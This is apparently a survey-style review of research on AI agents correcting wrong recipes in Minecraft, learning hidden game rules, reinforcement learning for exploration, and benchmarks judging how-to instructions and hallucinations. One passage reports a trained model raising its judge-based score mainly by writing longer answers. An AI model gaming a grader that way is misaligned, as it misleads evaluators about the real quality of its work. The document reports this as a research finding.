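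Nottingham and colleagues built DECKARD, an agent that treats a language model's recipes as guesses to test. It builds its first dependency graph from Codex's answers for 391 items, then alternates between two phases. In the "Dream" phase, it picks an item it has never obtained but whose predicted ingredients it can already get. If it has a goal, it considers only items on the predicted route to it. In the "Wake" phase, it gathers the ingredients and tries to obtain the item. If it succeeds, it marks the item as verified and replaces the predicted links with those it observed in the game.

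With Codex's guesses, DECKARD learned to make a stone pickaxe in 2.6 million game steps, compared with 32 million for a version without the language model. The unguided version trained itself to collect about 15 different materials, most of them useless for a pickaxe.

DECKARD can also recover from some wrong guesses. It eventually made glass, for example, and corrected Codex's wrong entry for it. Nottingham and colleagues tested this more systematically by starting with a correct graph and adding or removing links at random. Even with many errors, DECKARD still learned to make a stone pickaxe faster than the unguided version. The added links always named sand as an extra ingredient. Because an agent can find sand, those errors only delayed it, so this was an easier test than an invented ingredient would have been.

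DECKARD's weakness is that it learns a recipe only by successfully making the item, so repeated failures don't change the predicted recipe. After a set number of failures, it stops giving the item priority and explores more widely, which may turn up the right ingredients by accident. It also can't tell whether a failure came from a wrong recipe or a wrong action. This mattered less in its own tests, where each craftable item had a single command that worked whenever the ingredients were present.

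### How XENON decides what to blame

Lee and colleagues designed their agent, XENON, to correct recipes even when it has never seen them work. It first carries out its three handwritten plans and records the results, then uses the language model to predict the requirements of every other item. After that, ordinary software makes the corrections, and the model mainly suggests actions.

For each item, XENON can mine, craft or smelt. It counts the successes S(a, v) and failures F(a, v) of each action a for item v, and rules out an action when

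$$F(a,v) \ge S(a,v) + x_0, \qquad x_0 = 2$$

XENON therefore rules out an action after two failures if it has never worked, and after seven if it has worked five times. The margin allows for a controller that sometimes fails at a correct step. XENON accepts an action as valid if it has worked at least once and S(a, v) > F(a, v) − x<sub>0</sub>, and reuses it without prompting the model. Otherwise, it prompts the model to choose from the actions it hasn't ruled out and includes those that worked for similar items.

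XENON blames the recipe only after it has ruled out all three actions, which takes at least six failures. It then deletes the item's requirements, resets the counts and builds a new list by analogy:

1. It finds the three items with the most similar names among those it has already obtained. A small language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each name into a list of numbers so that software can measure the similarity.
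2. It combines everything those three items required into one list.
3. It asks for one of each tool or workstation, and for 2C of each material, where C is the number of revisions so far.

The new list usually contains too much, but this does little harm. When the agent gets the item, XENON checks which things disappeared from the inventory and stores only those. For mined items, it records the best pickaxe the agent was carrying, which can be stricter than the real rule but still leads to plans that work. For example, an agent that first mines coal with a stone pickaxe would record that coal needs a stone pickaxe, although a wooden one is enough.

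The table applies these rules to an example, the iron nugget, for an agent that starts with nothing and has a reliable controller. The three similar items come from Lee and colleagues' example, and C is 1 at the first revision.

| Stage | Listed requirements | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| First prediction | 1 iron ore, 1 crafting table | The agent gathers both and tries to mine a nugget. After two failures, XENON rules out mining |
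| Other actions | The same | Crafting fails twice because the agent has no ingot, and smelting fails twice |
| Blame | None | XENON deletes the list and looks up the iron ingot, iron pickaxe and iron shovel |
| Revision | 2 each of iron ore, coal, sticks and iron ingots; 1 furnace; 1 crafting table | The agent gathers everything and tries the actions again |
| Success | The same | Crafting works. One ingot disappears and nine nuggets appear |
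| Correction | 1 iron ingot | XENON stores the recipe and the action |

For comparison, Lee and colleagues tested self-correction, in which the language model is told that its answer failed and revises it. Given the same three similar items, the model repeated its original list for the nugget. When asked why digging had failed, it answered that the agent had no iron ore, although the inventory in the prompt listed two. It then chose digging again.

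### Invented items

Analogy can't correct the requirements of an item that does not exist. If XENON has revised an item's requirements more than three times without obtaining it, it marks the item as possibly invented and removes it from the requirements of everything that depends on it. Suppose the model had said that a bucket requires steel ingots. After removing steel ingots, XENON would make a new list for the bucket from similar items that it has obtained, and the list would probably include iron ingots.

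The marked item may still be real but hard to get, so XENON doesn't discard it. It changes the item's requirements to eight of every material it has used and tries again. This method is crude and gives the controller a lot of work.

Minecraft items that require redstone, such as the compass, show the effect. The model's predictions for these items were all wrong, and XENON had never seen a recipe that used redstone, so it couldn't infer the ingredient by analogy. It had to gather a stock large enough that it would probably include some redstone. XENON learned all six redstone items with a perfect controller, five with a good one, and none with a poor one.

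### How many recipes XENON learned

The first tests used two versions of Minecraft with graphics. In MineRL, a trained controller called STEVE-1 uses images to control the character and often fails to find things. In Mineflayer, handwritten code does the same work much more reliably. The scores are the approximate share of the 67 goal items for which the agent had the full set of requirements right after 400 episodes, or separate games.

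| Agent | MineRL | Mineflayer |
|---|---|---|
| XENON | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Self-correction | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| DECKARD | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| ADAM | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Self-correction did no better than DECKARD, which has no method for revising a recipe that keeps failing. ADAM's low score is weak evidence about its method, which is to work out recipes by leaving items out, because in this test it had to gather eight of every known material, including gold ingots, before trying anything new. STEVE-1 never collected more than seven units of gold in one episode.

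Lee and colleagues had to adapt all the rival agents. ADAM normally starts with a stocked inventory and a list of what to explore, and DECKARD trains its own controllers. The results therefore fairly compare ways to revise recipes, but not the original agents.

Even XENON left many errors uncorrected in MineRL. It learned 51% of the 51 items that its first graph made unobtainable, compared with 25% for self-correction. Twelve items depended on something the model had invented. XENON's reported score on these is 0.33, and every other agent's is zero. The paper describes the score as a number of items out of 12, which would mean that XENON recovered almost none. The score may instead be a ratio, in which case XENON recovered four items and left eight wrong.

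### Changing the rules

In the text simulator MC-TextWorld, where the controller never fails, XENON learned 97% of the requirement sets. Lee and colleagues then changed the rules for some items by replacing one ingredient with another chosen at random, changing the valid action from crafting to mining or smelting, or doing both. XENON's score stayed at 97%.

They also swapped parts of XENON for self-correction, or for no correction at all, to find out which parts mattered.

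| Correcting requirements | Correcting actions | Normal rules | Changed ingredients | Changed actions | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XENON | XENON | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| XENON | Self-correction | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| XENON | None | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Self-correction | XENON | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| None | XENON | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| None | None | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

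Self-correction raised the score from 0.84 to 0.93 when the model only had to choose the right action under normal rules, and from 0.13 to 0.30 when ingredients had changed. It failed completely when actions had changed. The model then had to learn that players now mine a finished tool out of the ground, and it never did, even after repeated failures.

In a related test, Lee and colleagues gave agents the correct recipes for redstone items, so the agents only had to pick the right action for each ingredient. The language model never succeeded within 300 steps, with or without self-correction. A program that picked actions at random but remembered which ones had failed did well as long as there were few actions to choose from.

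Another experiment changed the rules halfway through a run and told the agents which seven items had changed, but not how. XENON relearned all seven. When only ingredients changed, self-correction relearned 80% of the items and DECKARD 49%, but when actions changed, neither relearned any. XENON also did best when every agent started with a perfect graph of the ordinary game but played under changed rules.

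XENON learns more slowly when there are more possible actions, because it has to rule out every action before revising the recipe. Its score levelled off after about 1,400 steps with three actions and about 10,000 with 45. Raising the number of goals from 67 to 120 caused a smaller increase, from 1,400 steps to 2,600. Lee and colleagues suggest revising the recipe after a fixed number of failures, whichever actions the agent has tried.

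### From learned recipes to finished items

A correct graph is useful only if the agent can act on it. In MineRL, XENON obtained the goal item in 79% of attempts with the true recipes and 54% with the recipes it had learned.

| Group of items | True recipes | Learned recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Stone | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Iron | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Gold | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Diamond | 0.75 | 0.64 |
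| Armour | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Redstone | 0.75 | 0.00 |

The redstone row is the clearest evidence that missing knowledge was the obstacle, since the same agent with the same controller went from 75% with the true recipes to 0% without them. Where XENON had learned the recipes, as with gold, it did as well as with the true ones.

The best earlier agent in the comparison, Optimus-2, reached 45% with the true recipes and a much larger model, GPT-4V. Lee and colleagues took that figure from another paper rather than running Optimus-2 themselves. They did rerun its predecessor, Optimus-1, with XENON's seven-billion-weight model, and it reached 34%. Optimus-1 wrote the whole plan at once, and in 44% of its failed attempts the plan left out a necessary item. XENON never left one out because it asks the model for one action at a time.

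All these success rates depend on extra ore that the software places near the agent. Without it, XENON's success rate on iron items fell from 83% to 24%, and it never obtained a gold or diamond item. A planner that always produced correct plans did little better, with 27% on iron and 0% on gold and diamond. So without the extra ore, the controller limits performance, and correcting more recipes would not help.

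### Whether stronger models correct themselves

XENON's evidence against self-correction comes from a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a particular prompt. The prompt had flaws. Its printed example for charcoal lists "mine iron_nugget" as one way to get it, though this may be a misprint. The same model did much better in an easier setting, a text game about cooking where it had to match each instruction in a cookbook to one of six tools and nine actions. Self-correction succeeded in 75% of episodes there, compared with 9% for DECKARD and 100% for XENON.

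The best evidence on newer models comes from games whose rules they can't have memorised. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games with hidden rules, some of which contradict common sense. In one game, working hard does not get the player promoted, but stealing a colleague's lunch helps. Agents play each game for five rounds, or ten for the hardest games, and can use what they learned in earlier rounds. Each agent repeats this series three times per game, starting afresh each time. In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between rounds while the underlying rule stays the same.

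Scores are percentages of a reference score, which for most games is the best possible result. To measure learning, the researchers subtract the average score in the first rounds from the average in the last ones:

$$\text{Gain} = \frac{1}{k}\left(\sum_{t=T-k+1}^{T} y_t - \sum_{t=1}^{k} y_t\right), \qquad k = \min(3, \lfloor T/2 \rfloor)$$

Here y<sub>t</sub> is the average score in round t and T is the number of rounds. In a five-round game, k is two. The table shows some of the 11 models, all running in the same agent software, OpenCode.

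| Model | Average best score | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 50.2 | +17.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9 | 35.6 | +15.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |

The top three gains are too close to rank because repeated trials vary by about four points, but all three exceed GPT-5 Mini's gain by much more than that. The gains also appear to come from experience. In a separate comparison, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 barely improved, or got worse, when the software erased their memory between rounds.

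In logs from the game Poisoner, Kimi K3 corrected its beliefs better than GPT-5 Mini did. The player serves dishes to a king and works out his tastes from what he accepts. GPT-5 Mini kept choosing the first dish on the menu in several rounds, although the king had both accepted and rejected dishes in that position. Kimi K3 compared the accepted dishes, worked out that sourness didn't matter, and then tested temperature and salt.

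Strong models still settled on false rules. In GemForge, where players combine ingredients into gems, Claude Opus 5 failed at one combination and concluded that it should never combine third-tier gems. It then repeated a plan worth 426 points in a game where 791 are possible. In another run, software that rewrites the prompt between rounds turned a single failure, jade with opal, into an instruction to avoid a whole class of combinations, including one that would have worked.

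Li and colleagues conclude that agents may learn more from a full record of past play than from a summary, because they can return to the evidence when a rule turns out to be wrong. Their results support this only in part. The full record was best on every measure for Kimi K3, which gained 16.9 points with it and 14.8 with the best summarising method. For Claude Opus 5, two of the summarising methods produced slightly larger gains than the full record, and two produced a higher average best score.

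The agent software mattered about as much as the choice of model. Running GPT-5.6-SOL in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, instead of OpenCode raised its average best score from 57.0 to 74.3 and its gain from 14.5 to 22.2.

False notes can also outlast the game in which an agent wrote them. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports that some agents that kept memory files scored worse after 30 hours of play than at the start. One agent had recorded that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. When the researchers deleted that note, the agent built taller towers.

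People make such mistakes too, but often notice them. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games without instructions. In 144 sessions, they settled on 15 wrong conclusions about how a game worked and later corrected 11. In Learn2Play Bench, student players reached a new personal best straight after a setback in 13 of 39 cases (33%), compared with 52 of 238 (22%) for agents based on Claude Opus 5. The difference could be due to chance.

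Newer models learn from failure much better than XENON's small model did, at least when the game describes what happened. Learn2Play Bench doesn't show how they would handle a message that only says "failed", because its games describe what happened in text. It also doesn't separate correcting a false belief from learning something new.

Testing an agent's notes before it relies on them can catch false ones. In *Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (2026), a language model working with TextCraft proposes rules about when an action will fail, which software can run as Python checks. The model is prompted to verify that each rule agrees with every recorded success and failure. A single success with planks would disprove a rule such as "crafting with planks fails".

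The agent in *EvoBelief* (2026) also keeps rules that later play has supported. In a simulated household, it learned from cooling bread and again from cooling lettuce that an object gets cold only if the agent is holding it at the open fridge. When it later had to cool a mug, it used the rule to add the missing trip to the fridge.

### Training a model to drop a wrong default

All these methods keep corrections outside the model, in a graph or a file. Developers can also try to change the model itself with reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they led to a reward. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (November 2026), Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues examine when this replaces a wrong habit. They trained small language models from scratch on nine million simple puzzle games, so they knew exactly what the models had learned.

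In a typical puzzle, a locked chest blocks the way out and the player has a key and a hammer. The key normally opens the chest, but jams 20% of the time. In a small share of games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. The player sees "nothing" after every failure. If a share ν of locks has changed, the probability that this one has changed after k failures of the key is

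$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}$$

With ν at 5%, the probability rises to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. Switching to the hammer is the better choice once the probability passes about 44%, so an ideal player tries the key twice before switching.

By the same reasoning, the number of failures an agent tolerates should depend on how reliable its controller is. If the key jammed half the time, the ideal player would wait for four failures. XENON's allowance is fixed at two, whatever the controller's reliability. In MineRL, Lee and colleagues found that this setting had to balance tolerance of controller failures against wasted attempts.

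Before reinforcement learning, the small models chose the hammer at about the rate given by the formula, 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. Afterwards, the figures were 10% and 77%. The training made the models more likely to take the better option at each point, rather than simply strengthening the familiar habit.

This worked only if the models already tried the hammer often enough. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues made the timely switch rarer in the original training games and ran the reinforcement learning again. When the switch appeared in one in 23 decisions after two failures, the models learned it in nine of ten runs with small groups of attempts. When it appeared in at most one in 232, they learned it in none of 90 runs and became even less likely to try the hammer.

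The training method explains why. The model makes N attempts at the same puzzle, and the software compares each attempt's reward R<sub>i</sub> with the average for the group:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_j$$

A positive A<sub>i</sub> makes the actions in that attempt more likely. If every attempt fails, every A<sub>i</sub> is zero and the model learns nothing. The hammer becomes more likely only if at least one attempt in the group uses it and wins. If q<sub>i</sub> is the chance that a single attempt at puzzle i does so, and the model sees each puzzle r times, the expected number of successful groups is

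$$D = \sum_i r\left(1 - (1-q_i)^N\right)$$

A run had about a 10% chance of learning to switch with ten successful groups, meaning groups with at least one hammer win. The chance was 50% with about 35 such groups and 90% with 80. If 1% of attempts win with the hammer, dividing 6,400 attempts into groups of four gives 63 successful groups on average, while groups of 64 give only 47. Larger groups more often contain several winners, and the extra winners add little. By the researchers' fitted curve, the chance of learning to switch falls from about 81% to 65% with the larger groups.

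Learning was almost all or nothing. The models faced nine obstacles, each with its own usual tool. In 138 of 210 runs, they learned to switch tools on none of the obstacles, and in 53 they learned to switch on all nine. In the successful runs, the models seem to have learned a general rule, to try the other tool after repeated failure, and applied it even where they had hardly ever tried that tool. More training could also help them learn a rare switch. With four or eight times as many attempts, they learned the one-in-232 switch in 15 of 20 runs, almost exactly as predicted from the count.

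The models had at most 85 million weights and a vocabulary of 108 words, so the figure of 35 won't carry over to a commercial model. The researchers also tested OLMo-3-7B, an open model trained on ordinary text, on single decisions from the same puzzles. After one failure, it switched tools 95% of the time when the usual pairing was weak and 74% of the time when the pairing was strong. But it finished only 60% of ordinary games, mostly because it gave invalid commands, so they could not run the reinforcement learning on it.

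Larger models show a similar difficulty. In *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments. The agent had to turn on a red light bulb in another room. It kept trying to use the bulb from the room it was in, and more training did not help because it rarely looked in other rooms.

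One remedy combines notes with reinforcement learning. After each attempt, the agent writes itself a tip, for example that it searched the kitchen and bathroom without finding the wire. It can read these tips in later attempts, which makes it try more things. Some updates train it to take the successful actions without the tips. The agent also gets a small bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Its ScienceWorld score was 128.6% higher than with the ordinary method. A wrong tip can still mislead the agent in an attempt, but if the attempt scores below its group's average, training makes the actions it took in that attempt less likely.

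## Checking instructions where no game engine can decide

Running the game shows whether a furnace recipe works, but evaluators can't test instructions for selling a share of an apartment by carrying out the sale a thousand times. They instead compare the instructions with a reference text, usually using a language model to judge the match, although a seller may succeed with steps that differ from the published ones.

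### How-to instructions from the web

In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that about 8.5% of ChatGPT conversations ask for how-to advice. To test models on such advice, they started with 980,000 tutorial pages on 14 topics, from cooking and fitness to law and industrial work. GPT-4.1 extracted each page's goal and ordered steps. Software dropped procedures with fewer than five or more than 15 steps, and GPT-4.1 dropped pure calculations, creative tasks and lists whose order doesn't matter. It then made each remaining goal more specific and listed the materials the steps mention. The process cost $5,717 and produced 351,162 procedures, 7,000 of which became the test How2Bench.

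GPT-4.1 also removed procedures that depend on a particular product or on clicking through menus, because they go out of date and are hard to judge without the product. This filter would probably have removed a furnace recipe, a question about which button swaps weapons, and much everyday software support.

The model under test gets the goal, the materials and the number of steps, and writes that many one-sentence steps. The judge then compares them with the reference and lists any critical failures. A critical failure is an omission, addition, contradiction or piece of vagueness serious enough to keep the user from reaching the goal or to make the instructions unusable. If f(x) is the number of critical failures that the judge finds in the plan for procedure x, the score over a set D of procedures is

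$$\text{Score}(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x) = 0\big]$$

In one procedure, selling an apartment, the seller has to notify the co-owners, wait 30 days in case one of them wants to buy, and only then sell to someone else. A model's plan left out the wait, which is a missing prerequisite, like mining iron ore without a stone pickaxe. A plan for glazed nuts left out the cooking times and whether the lid should be on. Harmless differences, such as a different message on a gift, don't count as errors.

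The apartment case also has a version problem. The goal doesn't name a country, but the 30-day rule must come from a particular country's law. A model that correctly described another country's law would be marked wrong, just as a correct Bedrock recipe would be if checked against a Java answer key.

### How well the judge agrees with people

Even human annotators found it hard to agree on which failures were critical. In early trials, many either flagged every difference from the reference or missed obvious failures in fluent text. Their agreement was 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After better training and a qualification test, three annotators reached 0.59 on whether a plan had any critical failure, but only 0.31 on where the first one was. With a game, a checker can report the first failed step exactly.

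GPT-5 agreed with the majority of the three annotators on 83% of 200 plans, close to the 85% to 88% agreement between individual annotators and the others. To save money, Chang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3 8B, to imitate GPT-5's verdicts, and it agreed with the majority on 80.5%. That is well below the 96% for DeclineCraft's judge, whose task of sorting replies into abstentions, denials and answers was easier.

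The small judge gave these scores to a selection of models.

| Model | Plans without a critical failure |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 46.0% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 43.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 30.2% |

The judge's scores are better for ranking models than for estimating how often their instructions fail, so GPT-5's score doesn't show that a third of its how-to advice fails. The judge passed only 81% of the plans that people found free of critical failures. If that rate held for every model, a perfect one would score about 81%. Judges also differ in strictness. The small judge passed 30% of Qwen3 4B's plans, while GPT-5 passed 27% as a judge and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 16%. But when Chang and colleagues tried four judges on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the order of the models stayed the same.

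The judge also favours longer answers. In early experiments, rewriting a plan in more words could raise its score without changing the procedure. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B with reinforcement learning, using the judge's verdict as part of the reward. The model reached 48.6% when it was also rewarded for staying close to the reference's length. Without that additional reward, it reached 67.0%, almost level with GPT-5, by writing answers about 50% longer than the references. Some of the additional text may have been useful, but extra words alone don't raise a crafting plan's score when a checker runs the plan.

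Longer procedures failed more often, as the formula for crafting plans would predict. Each additional step lowered the odds that a plan had no critical failure by about 20%, after the researchers controlled for topic, materials and wordiness. Models also did better on food and education than on electronics and industrial work, so a good score on cooking instructions is weak evidence that a model can write instructions for repairing a machine.

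### Finding errors in everyday procedures

In *STEPBENCH* (October 2026), Rahmani, Wu and colleagues tried to find out which part of a procedure models get wrong. They used 6,885 procedures from wikiHow, a site of illustrated how-to articles. Experts had co-written 96% of the articles. GPT-4.1 selected suitable procedures, removed unnecessary steps and reordered steps that seemed out of sequence.

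For each procedure, models complete five short tasks and also write a whole plan from the goal alone. Each of the first four tasks has only one right answer. A model judge grades the fifth task and the plan, and accepts any step or plan without a critical failure.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the last step from four | 75.7% | 78.8% | 62.7% | 21.6% |
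| Choose a missing step from four | 73.6% | 78.2% | 30.5% | 26.3% |
| Find a step from another procedure | 66.5% | 71.1% | 57.3% | 48.0% |
| Put shuffled steps in order | 63.0% | 58.7% | 48.6% | 16.0% |
| Write the next step | 79.7% | 77.0% | 69.7% | 50.4% |
| Write the whole plan | 92.1% | 84.5% | 73.8% | 53.6% |

Models do better at writing a whole plan than at ordering steps they already have, partly because ordering is scored by exact match with one reference order. GPT-5.6 Sol matched that order for 87% of two-step procedures but only 33% of those with nine or more steps, and longer procedures also have more valid orders. A Minecraft player can build the furnace before or after mining the iron ore, but only one of these orders counts as correct. A dependency graph would separate real ordering errors from harmless differences, but wikiHow articles don't include one.

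Rahmani and colleagues adopted How2Everything's definition of a critical failure and also trained a small judge model on GPT-5's verdicts. The judge agreed with the majority of three people on 82.5% of 200 plans. It failed Llama 3.1 8B's plan to turn all-purpose flour into cake flour, which had the cook sift the flour repeatedly but never replace two tablespoons of it with cornstarch. In a plan for checking how long a Linux computer has been running, the command lacked an option that the reference used, but the judge accepted the plan because the option only changes how the result looks.

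The references were less reliable than the judge's agreement might suggest. People checked 200 of the edited procedures and, by majority vote, judged 81.5% of them correct. GPT-4.1 had accepted 96.6% of the references for How2Bench. The collections differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but GPT-4.1 may be more lenient than people.

Qwen3 32B also scored very differently on the two tests, writing plans without a critical failure for 46% of How2Bench's goals and 74% of StepBench's. How2Bench fixes the number of steps, limits each to one sentence and excludes short procedures, while StepBench does not restrict how the plan is written. Neither score measures how often the model's instructions would fail when someone followed them.

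Rahmani and colleagues also collected 214 procedures that wikiHow published in 2026, after most of the models were released. With category and length matched, scores on the first three tasks changed by 1.4 points or less, a stability the paper emphasises, and the models ranked in a similar order. But scores fell by 8.3 points on ordering, 7.5 on writing the next step, and 16.2 on writing the whole plan.

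Having read the older articles in training is unlikely to explain the whole drop in models' scores on the newer ones. When Chang and colleagues repeatedly trained two OLMo models on the pages behind a set of test procedures, the smaller model's scores rose by at most 3 points and the larger model's by at most 6. The newer articles may also cover less familiar tasks or have received less editing.

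### Checking claims against a rulebook

Board games have exact written rules, but usually no program that enforces them. *MeepleLM* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for claims about such games. Its system writes imitation player reviews to help designers predict how people will react to a game, so the checker tests reviews. It could test instructions in much the same way.

The checker is Gemini 3 Flash, with the rulebook in its prompt. It ignores opinions and strategic advice, and extracts claims about components, mechanics and procedures, usually 10 to 20 per review. It labels each claim as supported if the rulebook states it, inferred if it correctly summarises the rules, or contradicted. The score is

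$$\text{Rule accuracy} = \frac{N_{\text{supported}} + N_{\text{inferred}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

Models that had the rulebook scored between 97.9% and 99.5% for accuracy per claim, with MeepleLM at 98.9%. A version of MeepleLM without the rulebook scored 59.9%. Even at 98.9%, about one review in six would contain an error if each review made 15 claims and errors were independent.

The checker's weak point is that it has no label for claims the rulebook doesn't address. Its prompt treats a missing component as a contradiction, so the checker marks a review wrong if it mentions dice and the component list has none. This works because component lists are normally complete. But rulebooks often don't cover other matters, such as whether players may show each other their cards, and the checker must then choose among three labels that don't fit.

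Suppose a review makes 15 claims, of which the rulebook supports 12, contradicts one and doesn't address two. The accuracy is 80% if the checker labels the two unaddressed claims contradicted and 93% if it labels them inferred. With a fourth label for unaddressed claims, the evaluator could report 12 correct claims, one error and two open questions. A person could then look up the open questions in the publisher's corrections.

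Rulebooks can leave out details even when a game engine exists. Shadarevian and colleagues found wording problems in their generated card-game rulebooks, mostly missing details. When the researchers clarified a sentence and left the rest of the prompt unchanged, models made the same decision as before 84% to 94% of the time, a few percentage points less often than when the researchers repeated a prompt exactly. The gaps therefore had a small effect on play. They are a bigger problem for a checker without an engine, which has no way to determine the missing rule.

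### Hallucination as disagreement with a reference world

Each of these tests compares a model's answer with something different: a web page, a wikiHow article or a rulebook. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that researchers should always specify what they compare an answer with, and they propose a definition that requires it. It has these parts:

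- The reference world W consists of the possible states of the world, the history so far, and the rules. For a Minecraft question, this could be an unmodified copy of version 1.21.6.
- The view V is the part of the world the model can see, such as the question and some wiki passages.
- The conflict policy P determines which source wins when two disagree, for example the game files over the wiki.
- C(y) is the set of claims in the model's output y.
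- T<sub>W,P</sub>(x, c) gives the status of claim c for input x: true, false or unknown.

The output is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false:

$$y \text{ hallucinates} \iff \exists\, c \in C(y) : T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}$$

Under this definition, saying that a furnace takes nine cobblestones is a hallucination in the ordinary game, but not on a server whose data pack requires nine. Researchers can also use the definition to see why their results differ. Suppose a model is given a passage that includes Sherlock Holmes's address, and it answers that he is fictional and has none. Someone studying summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone studying general knowledge would call it correct.

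The definition also separates false beliefs from bad plans. A model that gets every recipe right but doesn't collect enough ore has made a planning error. The definition helps explain why retrieval works for some questions and not others, because retrieval gives the model more information but doesn't ensure that the model uses it properly.

For instructions, though, whether something counts as a hallucination depends largely on how the evaluator extracts claims, which *A Unified Definition* acknowledges is a design choice. The apartment plan without the 30-day wait may not contain any false sentences. It is a hallucination only if the evaluator reads it as also claiming that the listed steps are enough. *A Unified Definition* doesn't discuss omitted steps, which are among the most damaging errors in a plan.

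The definition also leaves out true claims that the model has no grounds for. If a model had guessed correctly that copper horse armor gives four points of protection, the definition would not count the guess as a hallucination, but researchers who define hallucination as unsupported content would.

The definition's formula also does not fully match its purpose. Liu and colleagues want to reserve the word for an inaccurate internal picture of the world, and to exclude cases where a model has low confidence in a claim but has learned to state it confidently. The formula uses only the claims in the output, which look the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires further tests, such as asking the question in another form or measuring the model's confidence.

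Kalai and colleagues, by contrast, think the main problem is that models guess when they should abstain. Liu and colleagues reply that abstaining prevents a false statement but doesn't complete the task. An agent that doesn't know a web page has a submit button can admit it is unsure, but it still won't submit the form. Both points are right. A model that doesn't know the recipe for a compass should say so, but the player still needs the recipe to make one.

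Outside games, nobody has a complete reference world. Liu and colleagues recommend using a fixed version of a limited source, such as a dated copy of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines. The score then measures agreement with that source, so where the source is wrong, a correct answer counts as a hallucination.

### The same models in grid worlds, chess and a computer terminal

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) applies the definition in three settings. The first is a set of small grid worlds with doors, fire and floods. The second is chess, where models answer questions such as whether a piece is under attack or what a move would change. In the third, models read a record, often tens of thousands of characters long, of a software agent's work in a Linux terminal and answer questions about files and commands. Programs mark all the answers. The table shows the share of wrong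 answers for some of the models.

| Model | Grid worlds | Chess | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, thinking | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking | 6.4% | 24.7% | 15.7% |
| o3 | 6.8% | 2.0% | 10.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.3% | 44.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o | 12.6% | 62.9% | 38.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28.1% | 62.9% | 51.8% |

Models that do well in one setting tend to do well in the others. Across the 12 models with comparable results in all three, the rank correlation between grid worlds and the terminal is about 0.87. Thinking explains some of this, since the six thinking models took the first six places in every setting. They could also use up to 16,000 tokens for thinking, while the others had 256 for the whole answer. Kimi K2.6 is the clearest exception, with a low error rate in the grid worlds but the highest of the 12 in the terminal.

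The kinds of error carried over much less well from the grid worlds to the terminal. GPT-5.5 got 25.3% of questions about causes and effects wrong in the grid worlds, but only 0.9% in the terminal. On questions that test whether a model recognises what it can't know, it got 0.1% wrong in the grid worlds and 23.1% in the terminal. Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking got 3.4% of those questions wrong in the grid worlds and 39.4% in the terminal. A developer who tested GPT-5.5 only in the grid worlds would have worried about its grasp of cause and effect and missed its trouble recognising what it can't know.

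Written information also misled models in both games. The models saw each chess position as a diagram, and in one test the researchers added the position's standard one-line code with two pieces swapped. GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0% and o3's from 2.0% to 6.0%. Even supplying correct rules doesn't always help a model predict what will happen. In one grid world, Claude Opus 4.6 had a higher error rate with an accurate notice of the rules (42.0%) than without it (28.4%).

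The terminal questions are the closest of the three to technical work, but a language model wrote them, and the researchers kept only those that the same model rated as difficult. They may overstate how often models go wrong in ordinary use. More importantly for how-to advice, all three settings test what a model believes about the state of a world, not whether it can write instructions that work.

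### Whether results from games carry over

The strongest reason to study errors in games is that researchers can separate the causes of those errors. They can change a recipe and see whether the model follows the new rule or the one it memorized, which nobody can do with property law. Labels are also cheap and exact in games. A simulator can check thousands of crafting plans for almost nothing, whereas Chang and colleagues paid $3,600 for people to judge 200 plans, and those people still disagreed fairly often. Some patterns appear in both settings, including missing prerequisites and more failures in longer plans.

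But game rules are unusually arbitrary. Someone who forgets a bread recipe can work out from experience that the dough has to go in the oven, but experience is little help with many Minecraft recipes. This suggests that tests on Minecraft recipes overstate how often models make mistakes about household tasks. The tests may be a better guide to models' mistakes about legal deadlines, official forms and software commands, which are often just as arbitrary.

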